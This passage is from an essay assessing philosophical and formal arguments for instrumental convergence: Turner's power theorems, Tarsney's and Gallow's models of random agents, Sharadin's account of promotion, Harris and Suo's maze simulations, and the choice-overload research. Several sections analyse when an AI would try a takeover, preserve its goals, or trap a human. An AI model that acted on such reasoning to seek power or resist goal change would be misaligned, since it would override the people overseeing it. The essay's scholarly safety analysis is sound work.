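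A defender of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated machine would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad finds this plausible, but then we have to ask how the machine evaluates its options instead of just counting states. If the defender instead accepts that the robot would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. I expect neither answer to help much with a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, since sheep are irrelevant to that goal and the machine would see that neither shutdown nor Dreamland offers any paperclips. But that expectation depends on knowing something about the machine's goal.

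### Turner's later judgement

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his blog post calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the work of preventing misaligned goals). He warned that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning (training an agent with rewards), so it could harm the intuitions of researchers who didn't already understand his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

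In the original theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, and the agent always acts to get as much reward as possible. In training, the reward is a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the agent's neural network, typically by making actions that led to high reward more likely. The trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all. Turner and Tadepalli had already noted that reward affects how a network behaves in new situations but doesn't ensure that it will try to maximise reward there.

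For example, suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot whenever a room is free of dust. It might learn to care about clean rooms, or it might learn only to run its brush along every wall, if that was enough to get the reward in training. Staying on may be optimal under the reward function, because a robot that is off cleans nothing. But a robot that has learned only this brushing habit has no goal that gives it a reason to resist shutdown. So we cannot find out how many trained robots would resist shutdown by counting the reward functions for which resistance is optimal.

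In his note, Turner does not make the same criticism of the 2022 paper, which he says treats reward functions more realistically. The paper's main theorem can apply to a training process even if the resulting agents do not want reward, provided that changing the rewards would lead the agents to bring about different outcomes. To find out whether a real training process has this property, researchers would have to train agents with different rewards and see what they do.

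## Whether power can rank choices when the goals are unknown

Turner's theorems compare actions by counting the reward functions that favour each one, but some choices can be ranked without counting. Suppose the traveller can have a ticket to the Alps, or a ticket at the same price that is valid for either the Alps or Crete. The flexible ticket is at least as good whatever her goal, because she can still use it to go to the Alps, and it is better if she turns out to prefer Crete. A friend could therefore recommend it without knowing her tastes. Decision theorists say that the flexible ticket dominates the other.

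Now suppose she has to choose between a ticket to the Alps and one valid for either Crete or Leeds. The Crete-or-Leeds ticket offers more destinations, but it is useless to her if she wants to ski, so no ranking of these tickets holds for every goal. Most real choices are like this, because gaining one option usually uses up time or money that would have kept another open. Ranking such choices by power requires some assumption about which goals are likely.

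### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney tries to extend dominance while assuming as little as possible about goals. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree until it reaches a final outcome. The agent chooses the path at some points, and chance determines it at others. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives the probability of each outcome. A position in the tree gives the agent more power if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

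The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises its expected utility. An observer who knows nothing about these utilities has a probability distribution over them that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change the probability, the observer doesn't rule out any range of utilities in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes. Tarsney calls such an agent random. His results do not require the values of different outcomes to be independent, unlike the early versions of Turner's theorems.

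He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Given a choice between two positions, a ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to. This has to be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions. He tests four definitions of power:

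| Definition | A position has more power if | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | more than half the time |
| Interiority | it also leaves room to adjust each of those lotteries in every direction | practically always |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the inclusion test after some outcomes trade places | at least half the time |
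| Permuted interiority | it meets the interiority test after some outcomes trade places | more than half the time |

The flexible ticket has more power by inclusion, because it allows a trip to the Alps, as the other ticket does, or to Crete. Suppose an agent has random preferences and never likes the two destinations equally. Half the time it prefers Crete and takes the flexible ticket. The other half it prefers the Alps, which either ticket allows, so it tosses a coin to choose a ticket. It therefore takes the flexible ticket three times in four.

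Two travel agencies can illustrate interiority. The first sends each customer to the Alps, Crete or Leeds at random, with equal probability. The second starts with the same probabilities but lets customers move up to ten percentage points from any destination to any other. Anyone who likes one destination more than another will do better with the second agency. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power may work like this, because they make success more likely whatever the agent is trying to do, though he admits this is an idealisation.

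An agent will also accept some risk to gain this kind of power. Suppose the destinations are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the traveller. The ordinary draw is worth 0.5 to her, and the adjustable one is worth 0.6 because she can move ten percentage points of probability from her least favourite destination to her favourite. If p is the chance that trying to switch agencies will leave her with nothing, she should try when (1 − p) × 0.6 is more than 0.5, which is true when p is below one in six.

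The permuted definitions ignore which particular outcomes a position offers. By permuted inclusion, the Crete-or-Leeds ticket has more power than the Alps ticket, and an agent with random preferences and no ties will choose it two times in three. But an extra option doesn't always make a path more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path gives a 1/2 chance of the Alps, 1/3 of Crete and 1/6 of Leeds. The other keeps Leeds at 1/6 and lets the agent choose between a 1/3 chance of the Alps with 1/2 of Crete, and a 1/6 chance of the Alps with 2/3 of Crete. Leeds has the same chance throughout, so the choice depends only on whether the agent prefers the Alps to Crete. A random agent is therefore equally likely to take either path.

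Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose one draw gives a 50% chance of the Alps, 30% of Crete and 20% of Leeds. The other swaps the chances for the Alps and Crete, but lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any destination to any other. Someone who cares only about the Alps should enter the fixed draw, because the adjustable one gives at most a 35% chance of going there. If an agent's values for the three destinations are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it will choose the adjustable draw 7 times in 12, which is a small advantage.

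These results may seem too obvious to matter. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) points out that if power means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, just as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are still informative because they show that agents will take risks for power and they support some more specific predictions. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it. So if survival and information are free, they cannot reduce the range of available lotteries.

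### Where the ranking runs out

Tarsney also proves that no definition of power that ranks every pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence, like a traveller's choice between two vouchers when there are three possible destinations. A veto voucher lets her rule out one destination and gives her a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. A boost voucher gives her a 3/5 chance of one destination she chooses and a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

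If she would love two of the places and hate the third (values 1, 1 and 0), the veto is worth 1 to her and the boost is worth 4/5. If she would love only one (values 1, 0 and 0), the veto is worth 1/2 and the boost 3/5. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please", and it mostly wants protection against the worst outcomes. The second kind is "hard to please" and mostly wants a better chance of the best outcome.

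If nearly all agents are easy to please, a random one will nearly always choose the veto, and if nearly all are hard to please, a random one will nearly always choose the boost. An observer can be equally ignorant in both cases about which destination the agent likes. A complete ranking must rank one voucher at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong for one of these distributions.

A hard-to-please traveller would do better with the boost voucher, but one seemingly reasonable measure of power ranks the veto voucher higher. This measure is an agent's average ability to bring things about. For every possible set of destinations, we find the highest probability the agent can give to ending up somewhere in that set, then average these probabilities. The veto voucher scores about 0.69 and the boost voucher 0.65.

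We could make a definite forecast if we assumed more. If her favourite is worth 1, her least favourite 0 and the other place x, the veto is better whenever x is above 1/3. If we assume the values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is true two times in three. But that figure depends on the spread we assume, and not knowing which destination she likes is no reason to assume an even one.

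### Agents close to absolute power

The missing rankings matter less if an agent might become able to bring about any outcome it likes, which Tarsney calls absolute power. Absolute power ranks above any lesser position because it includes all of that position's options and more. No agent is likely to achieve it fully, but an agent that could bring about nearly anything with near certainty would do almost as well.

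Such an agent still has to decide whether trying to take over is worth the risk. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An easily pleased agent that can expect 0.95 by cooperating with people should try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while a hard-to-please agent that can expect only 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10%. How easily the agent is pleased determines how much risk it should take, just as it determined which voucher it should choose.

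Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence would be most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It might provide little information about systems in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people have rivals. He adds that the exact probability may not matter much for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be worrying enough.

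### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also treats an agent's desires as a random sample, but finds much less support for Bostrom's list. His main assumptions are that every possible world satisfies the agent's desires equally well on average, that any world is as likely to be better than this average by a given amount as worse by the same amount, and that how much the agent likes some worlds is independent of how much it likes others.

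Gallow's worlds are more detailed than Tarsney's outcomes because they include what the agent did to get there. A week in Crete that began with a flexible ticket is a different world from one that began with an ordinary ticket, and an agent might prefer either. Similarly, a machine that wants to calculate pi might not want to take time away from its calculations to deal with humanity. Gallow calls choices described in this detail "grand world" decisions and argues that all real decisions are of this kind.

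Describing choices this way removes the easy cases of dominance. Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, or press a button that picks one at random. If it cares only about the outcome, pressing the button can never be its only best choice. But an agent that likes surprises might prefer the button. Gallow proves that in a grand world decision, every action is the best one under infinitely many possible desires.

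He also proves that, if an agent's desires are random, any two actions are equally likely to be the better one. Differences appear only with three or more actions, and they favour actions that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain action is an average over several worlds, so it usually falls in the middle and is less likely to be the highest.

Gallow measures this effect by also assuming that the values of all worlds follow the same bell curve. Suppose one action leads to a single world for certain and two others are each a coin toss between two further worlds. The certain action is best about 37% of the time, and each of the others just under 32%. In Gallow's own illustration, the three probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%. Even if the other two actions each led to one of a hundred equally likely worlds, the certain action would be best only about 48% of the time.

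Every action also has a minimum probability of being best. If an action's outcome is so uncertain that its value is almost exactly average, it is best only when all the others are below average. Each of the others is below average half the time, so with n actions available, it is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25% with three actions and 12.5% with four.

### What changes when choices come in sequence

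The effect is larger when choices come in sequence. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and each day must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If its preferences among the ten are random, the first prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it should wait on the first day nine times in ten.

Gallow considers two theories of how a rational agent makes such choices. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and nine of the ten plans here begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent decides what to do now by predicting what it will want to do at each later stage, so here it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Both kinds of agent tend to keep more choices open, although Gallow doesn't expect the effect to be equally large for both in general.

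This is consistent with his result that any two plans, such as taking the prize on day one and waiting for the prize on day six, are equally likely to be better. But someone forecasting the agent's first move has to compare taking the first prize with all the plans that begin with waiting. Waiting can therefore be a very likely first step even if no single plan that begins with it is very likely.

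A similar argument applies to keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. If it cares only about a and b, then half the time it prefers b and should keep its desires, and otherwise both options are equally good. If it also cares whether its desires change, it has to compare getting a after the change with the better of getting a or b with its desires unchanged. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three.

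Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, desire preservation, and other philosophers dispute even that. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about the agent after the change. But the agent in Gallow's example decides while it still has its old desires, and the change often makes things worse by those desires.

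Gallow finds no general tendency towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or acquiring resources. He uses Russian roulette to show that keeping choices open is different from staying alive. An agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying and face the same choice again if it survives. With a limit of ten rounds, ten of the eleven possible plans begin with playing, so a resolute agent equally likely to choose any plan would almost certainly play. Yet an agent that planned to play all ten rounds would die about 84% of the time. Tarsney's definitions don't rank the two first moves, because playing cannot guarantee survival and the safe option offers no later choices.

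He is also cautious about what his results imply for people. Eliminating humanity might make the future more predictable, but people would resist in unpredictable ways, so trying to eliminate them could leave more to chance than not trying. An action can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be very unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500 million than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

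Gallow doubts that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. He may be right about untested technology, but money often makes an outcome more certain, as when the traveller can take a taxi if her bus breaks down. In such cases, his results seem to favour having the money, at least if getting it isn't a gamble.

Some people answer Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire power with so few drawbacks that it would have little reason not to. He replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this claim assumes something about its desires. That is a good reply for a drawback like having to lie, which an agent may or may not mind. It is weaker for the time an attempt takes and the risk that it fails, because these matter for a great many goals and greater skill reduces both.

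### How much ignorance can justify

These results depend on assumptions about goals to different degrees. If the agent cares only about final outcomes, we can show that the flexible ticket is at least as good as the ordinary one without assuming any distribution over goals. But the claim that a random agent will choose the Crete-or-Leeds ticket two times in three requires symmetry between the destinations. Gallow's result about chance also requires independence and a bell curve.

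His claim that any two actions are equally likely to be better depends heavily on his assumption that worlds are equally likely to be better or worse than average. Suppose instead that each world has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. One action leads to a single world, and another leads to one of a hundred different worlds, each equally likely. The uncertain action is better about 63% of the time, because at least one of its hundred worlds is likely to be valuable. The certain action is better only about 1% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If agents value so few worlds, leaving more to chance is usually the better choice.

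Independence is also a strong assumption. It implies that an agent who loves Crete is no more likely than anyone else to enjoy a week there if the trip began with a different ticket. This gives a lot of weight to agents that care about arbitrary details of how they got somewhere, and makes general-purpose resources look less useful than they would be to an agent that cares mostly about where it ends up. Tarsney's coarser outcomes have the opposite problem, because they leave out any dislike the agent has of the means.

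Symmetry, which looks like the natural way to represent ignorance, has implications that depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as Thorstad's Dreamland illustrates. If we list five nearly identical ski resorts and one beach, symmetry implies a five in six chance that the traveller's favourite is a ski resort. But even an observer who knows nothing about the traveller's goals knows that the five resorts are alike and that the traveller will probably have similar opinions of them.

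An alien mind might see large differences between resorts that look the same to us, but that gives us no reason to think our list divides the outcomes as such a mind would. Observers of a real AI system also know something about how its designers trained it. Gallow suggests that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, though he sets this aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney likewise says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

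### What it means to promote a goal

Philosophers have often looked for things that everyone has reason to want, whatever their goals. John Rawls, for example, based his theory of justice partly on "primary goods", which people would want whatever their idea of a good life. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin, 2024) notes that philosophers before Bostrom mostly used this idea to reach hopeful conclusions, such as that people have reason to cooperate. Sharadin argues that Bostrom's darker conclusion depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal.

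Bostrom seems to mean that the action makes success more likely, but this leaves open what it is more likely than. Sharadin gives the example of an academic who wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes now and then, and 0.1% if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance before he decides is about 91%. If we compare the chance under each plan with 91%, publishing now and then counts as a setback, even though it gives him a far better chance than not publishing. Comparing each action with doing nothing fails in other cases. If an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing should count as promoting his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

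Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. Publishing occasionally promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete without a stated alternative. Acquiring those resources may help a machine calculate pi compared with sitting idle. Compared with running the calculation on the computers it already has, acquiring more may help or hinder, depending on how long the machine has and how likely it is to fail.

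Another account, from Sharadin and Dellsén's *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, considers how well the world fits a goal, not just whether the agent fully achieves it. It averages this fit over all of an action's possible outcomes and compares the result with the average for an alternative. Sharadin argues that this account does not support Bostrom's conclusion either. He also suspects that any reasons machines have to acquire extreme resources are usually very weak.

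This is a good objection to statements of instrumental convergence that call power useful without comparing it with anything. It is much weaker against Tarsney's results, because each of his definitions already concerns a choice between two positions.

### Robust plans and control over resources

Levinstein and Rushing think an agent with a distant goal will usually seek what they call goal robust power, a position from which it can still succeed if things go wrong. A chess player who can't yet see how to win tries to control the centre of the board because it helps against most moves her opponent might make. Diversified investments and spare military supplies are useful for the same reason.

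An agent that knows its own goal can use this kind of power to rank positions. An outside observer can't do this as easily, because what makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A car helps someone get to work on time only if she can drive. Someone who wants a hundred thousand followers on Twitter could become famous first, pay people to follow her, write cruel jokes or take over the world, and the best method depends on what she is good at.

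Some argue that robust planning need not lead to control over the resources people depend on. A mathematician will cross the street for $10 million, but she may be unwilling to spend years getting rich, because that would leave her less time to prove theorems. Likewise, a machine whose goal is to calculate pi might try to maintain an economy that can keep making and improving chips instead of seizing chip factories. An AI with no body might also want people around to trade with.

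In another, less reassuring example, they suggest that the pi machine might spread hardy, pi-calculating microbes throughout the galaxy, because these could survive disasters and rival civilisations better than computers could. This plan might not leave much room for people. The plan to maintain an economy is safer for them, but only while they remain the machine's most dependable source of chips.

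## When more power or more options makes things worse

Extra options can leave an agent worse off, despite the argument that it can always ignore them. The proof that option value cannot be negative depends on this argument, and so do Tarsney's rankings. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Harmful Options*, accepts the argument for an ideal agent but describes several ways it fails for people. It can also fail for an ideal agent if somebody else reacts to what the agent is able to do.

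### Keeping and comparing options

A chooser can't safely ignore an option until she knows it is worse, and finding out takes effort. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line of code if its only legal move were the winning one. With thirty legal moves, the program has to search and may run out of time before finding the right one.

The harm from having more options depends heavily on how the traveller chooses among them. Suppose each of her tickets will be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the time and worry of comparing two tickets takes away 0.01. If she compares each ticket with every other, four tickets leave her with 0.74 on average, but ten leave her with only 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 she would get from a single ticket. If she compares each ticket only with the best one so far, ten tickets need nine comparisons and leave her with 0.82.

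Options can also be expensive to store. *The Options Cage*, an essay on a website about financial options, imagines someone who rents a larger apartment to hold clothes she will never wear, including a ball gown in case she gets invited to the Oscars. The choose-power rule assumes that options take little money or effort to keep and compare, but she pays more rent to keep hers.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that extra options can do harm even if comparing them takes no effort. Someone who must open one of two doors, with a lady behind one and a tiger behind the other, has an even chance of survival. Adding a third door with another tiger behind it reduces her chance to one in three. She would survive if she could see which doors hid the tigers before choosing. The rule works only for people who learn what they need to know before they choose.

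Rejected options can also make a person enjoy their choice less. Yudkowsky cites research in which people were between 2 and 2.5 times as sensitive to losses as to gains. He suggests that a diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen feels the loss of the other thirteen. Yudkowsky himself orders dessert quickly and puts the menu away.

Whether a longer menu makes the diner worse off depends on how strongly she feels regret. Suppose the desserts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she regrets only the best one she turned down. With n desserts, the best is worth n/(n + 1) on average and the second best (n − 1)/(n + 1). If regret reduces her satisfaction by half the value of the second best, she ends up with 1/2 on average however long the menu is, the same as if there were only one dessert. If regret reduces it by more than half that value, every added dessert makes her worse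 off.

Comparison can make an option less satisfying even without regret. A luxury car looks impressive beside an ordinary saloon, but beside other good cars it is slower than one, more expensive than another and uses more fuel than a third. Someone who would have been delighted to receive a £10 book may be less pleased if she could have had a £6 one instead, because she now thinks of herself as having gained only £4.

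Yudkowsky thinks an option can do harm even if nobody seriously considers taking it. He imagines a computer game with a corridor, always visible at the edge of the screen, that leads past every enemy to the goal. A player who refuses to use it may still enjoy the game less, because she knows during every fight that she could have avoided it. He also imagines a Devil who makes someone miserable by offering wishes and never granting one. The formula for option value assumes that a ski week is worth the same to the traveller whatever else she could have done, but the player's enjoyment depends on her other options.

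### The choice-overload experiments

The best-known evidence that too many options harm people is a series of experiments published in 2000 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes these experiments and reviews the research that followed. In one experiment, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off. More people stopped at the larger display, but 30% of those who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with only 3% of those who saw 24.

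In another experiment, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated their satisfaction with the chocolate at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. When Iyengar and Lepper offered a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part, 48% of the people who had chosen from 6 accepted it, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

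Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these large differences. Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment with 504 people at an upscale supermarket in Germany and found almost no difference. Greifeneder found no harm from a larger choice of exotic chocolates, and an attempt to reproduce the effect with jelly beans also failed. Retailers' records don't suggest a general problem either. Sales sometimes rose when shops cut the number of items they stocked, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

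Scheibehenne and his colleagues then combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, having more options made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 in favour of more options to 0.12 against. Published experiments were somewhat more likely to report overload than unpublished ones, and newer experiments were less likely to do so than older ones.

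The average hides real differences between experiments. Chance explained only about a third of the variation, although most of the rest came from a few studies with large effects in both directions. People with expertise or clear preferences did better with more options. In a chocolate experiment by Alexander Chernev, people who had a clear idea of their ideal chocolate were more attached to their choice when they picked it from 16 than from 4, while people without a clear idea were less attached when they picked from 16.

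Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these findings. Chernev and two colleagues commented on the review in the same issue, and *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman* continues the argument. More recently, Long and colleagues reported an overload effect in online shopping recommendations. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they advise retailers to test how many products to recommend instead of assuming that more is better.

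The evidence is a problem for the choose-power rule because the rule is meant to help people without clear preferences, though it doesn't justify a general fear of choice. The experiments may exaggerate the difficulty of choosing, since someone at a tasting table has a few minutes to choose among unfamiliar jams and little chance to find out what she likes. But if the traveller reaches the gate with thirty tickets and still doesn't know what she wants, she is in much the same position as the shopper with 24 jams.

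### Saving without spending

A person can also follow the rule correctly every year and never benefit from it. Suppose the traveller's savings grow by 5% a year, a holiday is worth as much to her as she spends on it, and she has a 2% chance of dying in any year. Waiting a year multiplies the expected value of her holiday by 1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.03. Waiting one more year therefore always has a higher expected value than going now, but if she always waits, she will die without taking a holiday.

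This example is artificial, because holidays don't keep improving in proportion to their price and the risk of death rises with age. At some point the calculation would favour going, but she might not repeat it if saving had become a habit. *The Options Cage* quotes a comparison with someone who spends a lifetime filling the petrol tank without ever driving. It adds that people find options harder to use once they value them for their own sake, and gives the example of a stingy rich person.

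The essay also quotes Professor Mihir Desai, who says that people who collect prestigious degrees and jobs become "habitual acquirers of safety nets". They intend to use their security to take a risk later, but then find it too comfortable to give up. He thinks the years spent acquiring options change people, so by the time they have enough, they may no longer want what the options were for. The rule assumes that people will eventually use what they acquire, and that they will still care about what they acquired it for.

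Desai doesn't think these people deserve pity. In his experience, they often end up happier than people who stake everything on one big payday before starting the life they want. Some may have wanted security all along, in which case they have achieved their final goal.

Byrne Hobart, another writer quoted in the essay, makes a financial argument against collecting options. Every financial option has a seller as well as a buyer, so if people are generally too keen to hold options, buyers will tend to overpay. This is reasonable for traded contracts, but it has little bearing on learning Spanish or looking after your health, because no seller sets a price for those based on how much you want to keep your options open.

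### Things that only commitment brings

Some valuable things, such as expertise, are available only to people who give up other options. *The Options Cage* repeats an estimate that mastering something takes about seven years. Suppose a student has ten years to practise and will eventually discover that she prefers either the violin or the piano, with equal probability. Mastering the one she prefers is worth 10 to her, mastering the other is worth 4, and playing both as an amateur is worth 2.

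If she divides her time equally, she keeps both options open and ends up with 2. If she picks an instrument at random and practises it for seven years, she ends up with 7 on average. So she should commit before she knows which she prefers, even though she has an even chance of choosing wrong. The rule fails here because keeping the piano open makes the violin less valuable, whereas holding a ticket to Crete didn't make the traveller's skiing any worse.

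Trust can work in a similar way, because it depends on what other people expect. A carpenter hired to build a kitchen may turn down other work and buy special tools for a client who has signed a contract, but not for one who wants to be free to leave next week. The client who keeps that freedom seems to have more options, but she can't get a good kitchen.

### Giving up an option to win a bargain

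The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can sometimes gain by destroying one of her own options. Suppose an airline cancels the traveller's flight and offers her and another passenger £300 between them, provided that they agree how to divide it before the desk closes. Each can insist on £200 or be willing to accept less. If one insists and the other is flexible, the flexible one gets £100. If both are flexible, they split the money equally, and if both insist, they get nothing. Each cell gives the traveller's payment first:

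| | Other passenger insists | Other passenger is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller insists | £0, £0 | £200, £100 |
| Traveller is flexible | £100, £200 | £150, £150 |

Each would like to insist if the other is going to be flexible, but neither knows what the other will do. If both choose at random, there is an equilibrium in which each insists one time in three and expects about £133, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. One time in nine, both insist and get nothing.

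Now suppose the traveller hands in a signed form that accepts £200 and nothing less, then leaves on the next train and switches off her phone, so she can't change her mind. The other passenger can take £100 or get nothing, so he takes £100 and she gets £200. She has gained about £67 by giving up the option to accept less.

This works only if he knows what she has done. If he has already handed in a form of his own, or never hears about hers, they may both lose everything. The usual argument for having options fails here because he responds to what she is able to do. She could have kept her flexibility and resolved never to use it, but he might not have believed her.

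An agent would not need to destroy the option if other people could reliably predict its resolve. Yudkowsky makes a similar point using Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor with an excellent record has put £1,000 in box A. It has also put £1 million in box B if it expected the player to leave box A alone, and nothing otherwise. A player who can take only box B will probably find the million. Yudkowsky thinks a rational player shouldn't regret being offered both boxes, because she can leave box A alone and the predictor will have expected her to. She would regret the offer only if she expected to make the worse choice and take both.

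### Provoking rivals

Gathering power can also prompt others to gather it, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. General-purpose resources are particularly alarming to observers who don't know what they are for, because they would serve a hostile goal as well as a peaceful one. If a town hires two hundred armed guards in case they are needed, the next town may hire guards too. It is unlikely to react that way to snowploughs, which are useful for little except clearing snow.

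Suppose the guards are worth 10 to the town if its neighbour does nothing. If the neighbour responds, the town ends up 5 worse off than if it had never hired them. Hiring them is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is below two thirds. If the town counts how useful the guards are for every goal it might have but ignores how its neighbour might respond, it will hire them even when a response is certain.

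Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used simulations to study how one agent's power affects another's. They placed two agents, one representing a person and the other a powerful AI system, in a maze with 31 open squares. A state is the pair of the agents' positions, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 states. Each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state, independent of the other agent's rewards, so neither agent aims to help or harm the other.

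The simulated person first learns the best way to move for her own reward function while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then fix her behaviour and let the AI learn the best response to it. They chose this order to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average how well each agent can expect to do from each state, which gives a two-agent version of Turner's POWER.

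Their measure of conflict is the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the states. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents favour the same states, and a negative one means that the states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. They tested short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99), first allowing both agents to occupy the same square and then forbidding it:

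| | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in every case, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. For example, when short-sighted agents could share a square, the person's POWER in one position was 0.680 if the AI stood in a corridor but 0.653 if the AI stood at a junction, where it had more ways to move.

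Forbidding the agents to share a square reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. They got in each other's way when they stood close together, so both did better by keeping apart. The same rule made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER in states where it could trap the person in a dead-end corridor, and the person's POWER was low in those states. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as Harris and Suo raised γ above about 0.9.

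Part of the conflict comes from how the rewards are set up. When the agents can share a square, neither can block the other. They affect each other only because each agent's reward depends on both positions, so the person faces a different set of rewards whenever the AI moves. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the correlation would be zero. The corridor is better evidence of competition, because a trapped person would do badly even if her reward depended only on her own position.

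The simulation also favours the AI, since the person cannot change her behaviour once the AI starts exploiting her. Both agents are trying only to collect reward, not to gain POWER, so a negative correlation means that their interests conflict, but not that they are fighting. Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs drawn from a few examples, which seems right.

Harris and Suo also found that agents with identical rewards have identical POWER in every state. On a smaller grid of nine squares, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated, and rose to zero when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. If this held more widely, a modest overlap in goals would be enough to stop one agent from losing POWER, on average, when the other gains it. But the threshold depends on how they mixed shared and unrelated rewards, so it is not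 an estimate for real people and machines.

### What power does to judgement

Power may also change how its owner thinks. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and to use it for themselves once they have it. They need not be lying or planning this. In his account, their ancestors sincerely believed the old rulers were corrupt, took over, behaved in much the same way and left more descendants.

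If this is true, feeling justified in taking power is poor evidence that taking it would be right. Suppose taking over would benefit the tribe in one case out of ten. A person with good judgement might feel justified in 90% of the cases where it would help and 10% of the cases where it wouldn't. When she feels justified, she has a 50% chance of being right. If bias raises that 10% to 60%, her chance of being right drops to about 14%, barely above the 10% chance before she consulted her feelings.

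Yudkowsky therefore recommends that people who care about the tribe should never cheat to gain power, even when the tribe would benefit, though this rule sounds absurd. He considered limiting it to cases where taking power only seems beneficial, but expected people to reply that in their case it really would be. He calls this reasoning "reflective consequentialism". People who follow it still judge actions by their results, but allow for the fact that their brains are unreliable at predicting those results.

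The rule depends on the direction of the bias. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that overestimate how much they harm others by helping themselves. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule to look after themselves even when it seemed to hurt the tribe. He also thinks a well-designed AI would not need the human rule, because the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific product of human evolution and would not appear in a machine's code by itself. He was writing in 2008 about machines whose designers would choose how they reasoned, so the argument may not apply to systems that learn from human writing.

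His evolutionary story is plausible, but the essay includes no measurements of how often power corrupts people or how badly. A simpler explanation for some of the pattern could be that ruthless people are more likely to seek power. His rule also forbids only cheating to get power. It gives the traveller no reason to avoid saving money or learning a language, though it should make her suspicious if she finds herself planning to seize power for other people's benefit.

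Corruption is a problem for the choose-power rule because the rule assumes that a person who gains power will use it for the goals she eventually discovers. If having power distorts her view of those goals, she may mistake an excuse to keep the power for a goal she has discovered.

### What is left of the shortcut

A defender of the choose-power rule can reply that a full calculation would include all these drawbacks. The diner should subtract her regret from the value of a longer menu, and the town should allow for its neighbour's guards. In the dispute over the £300, the traveller should compare having only the option to insist with having both options, and she would then see that having only the one is worth more. On this view, anyone who ends up worse off with more options has calculated badly, and the theory of option value is still correct.

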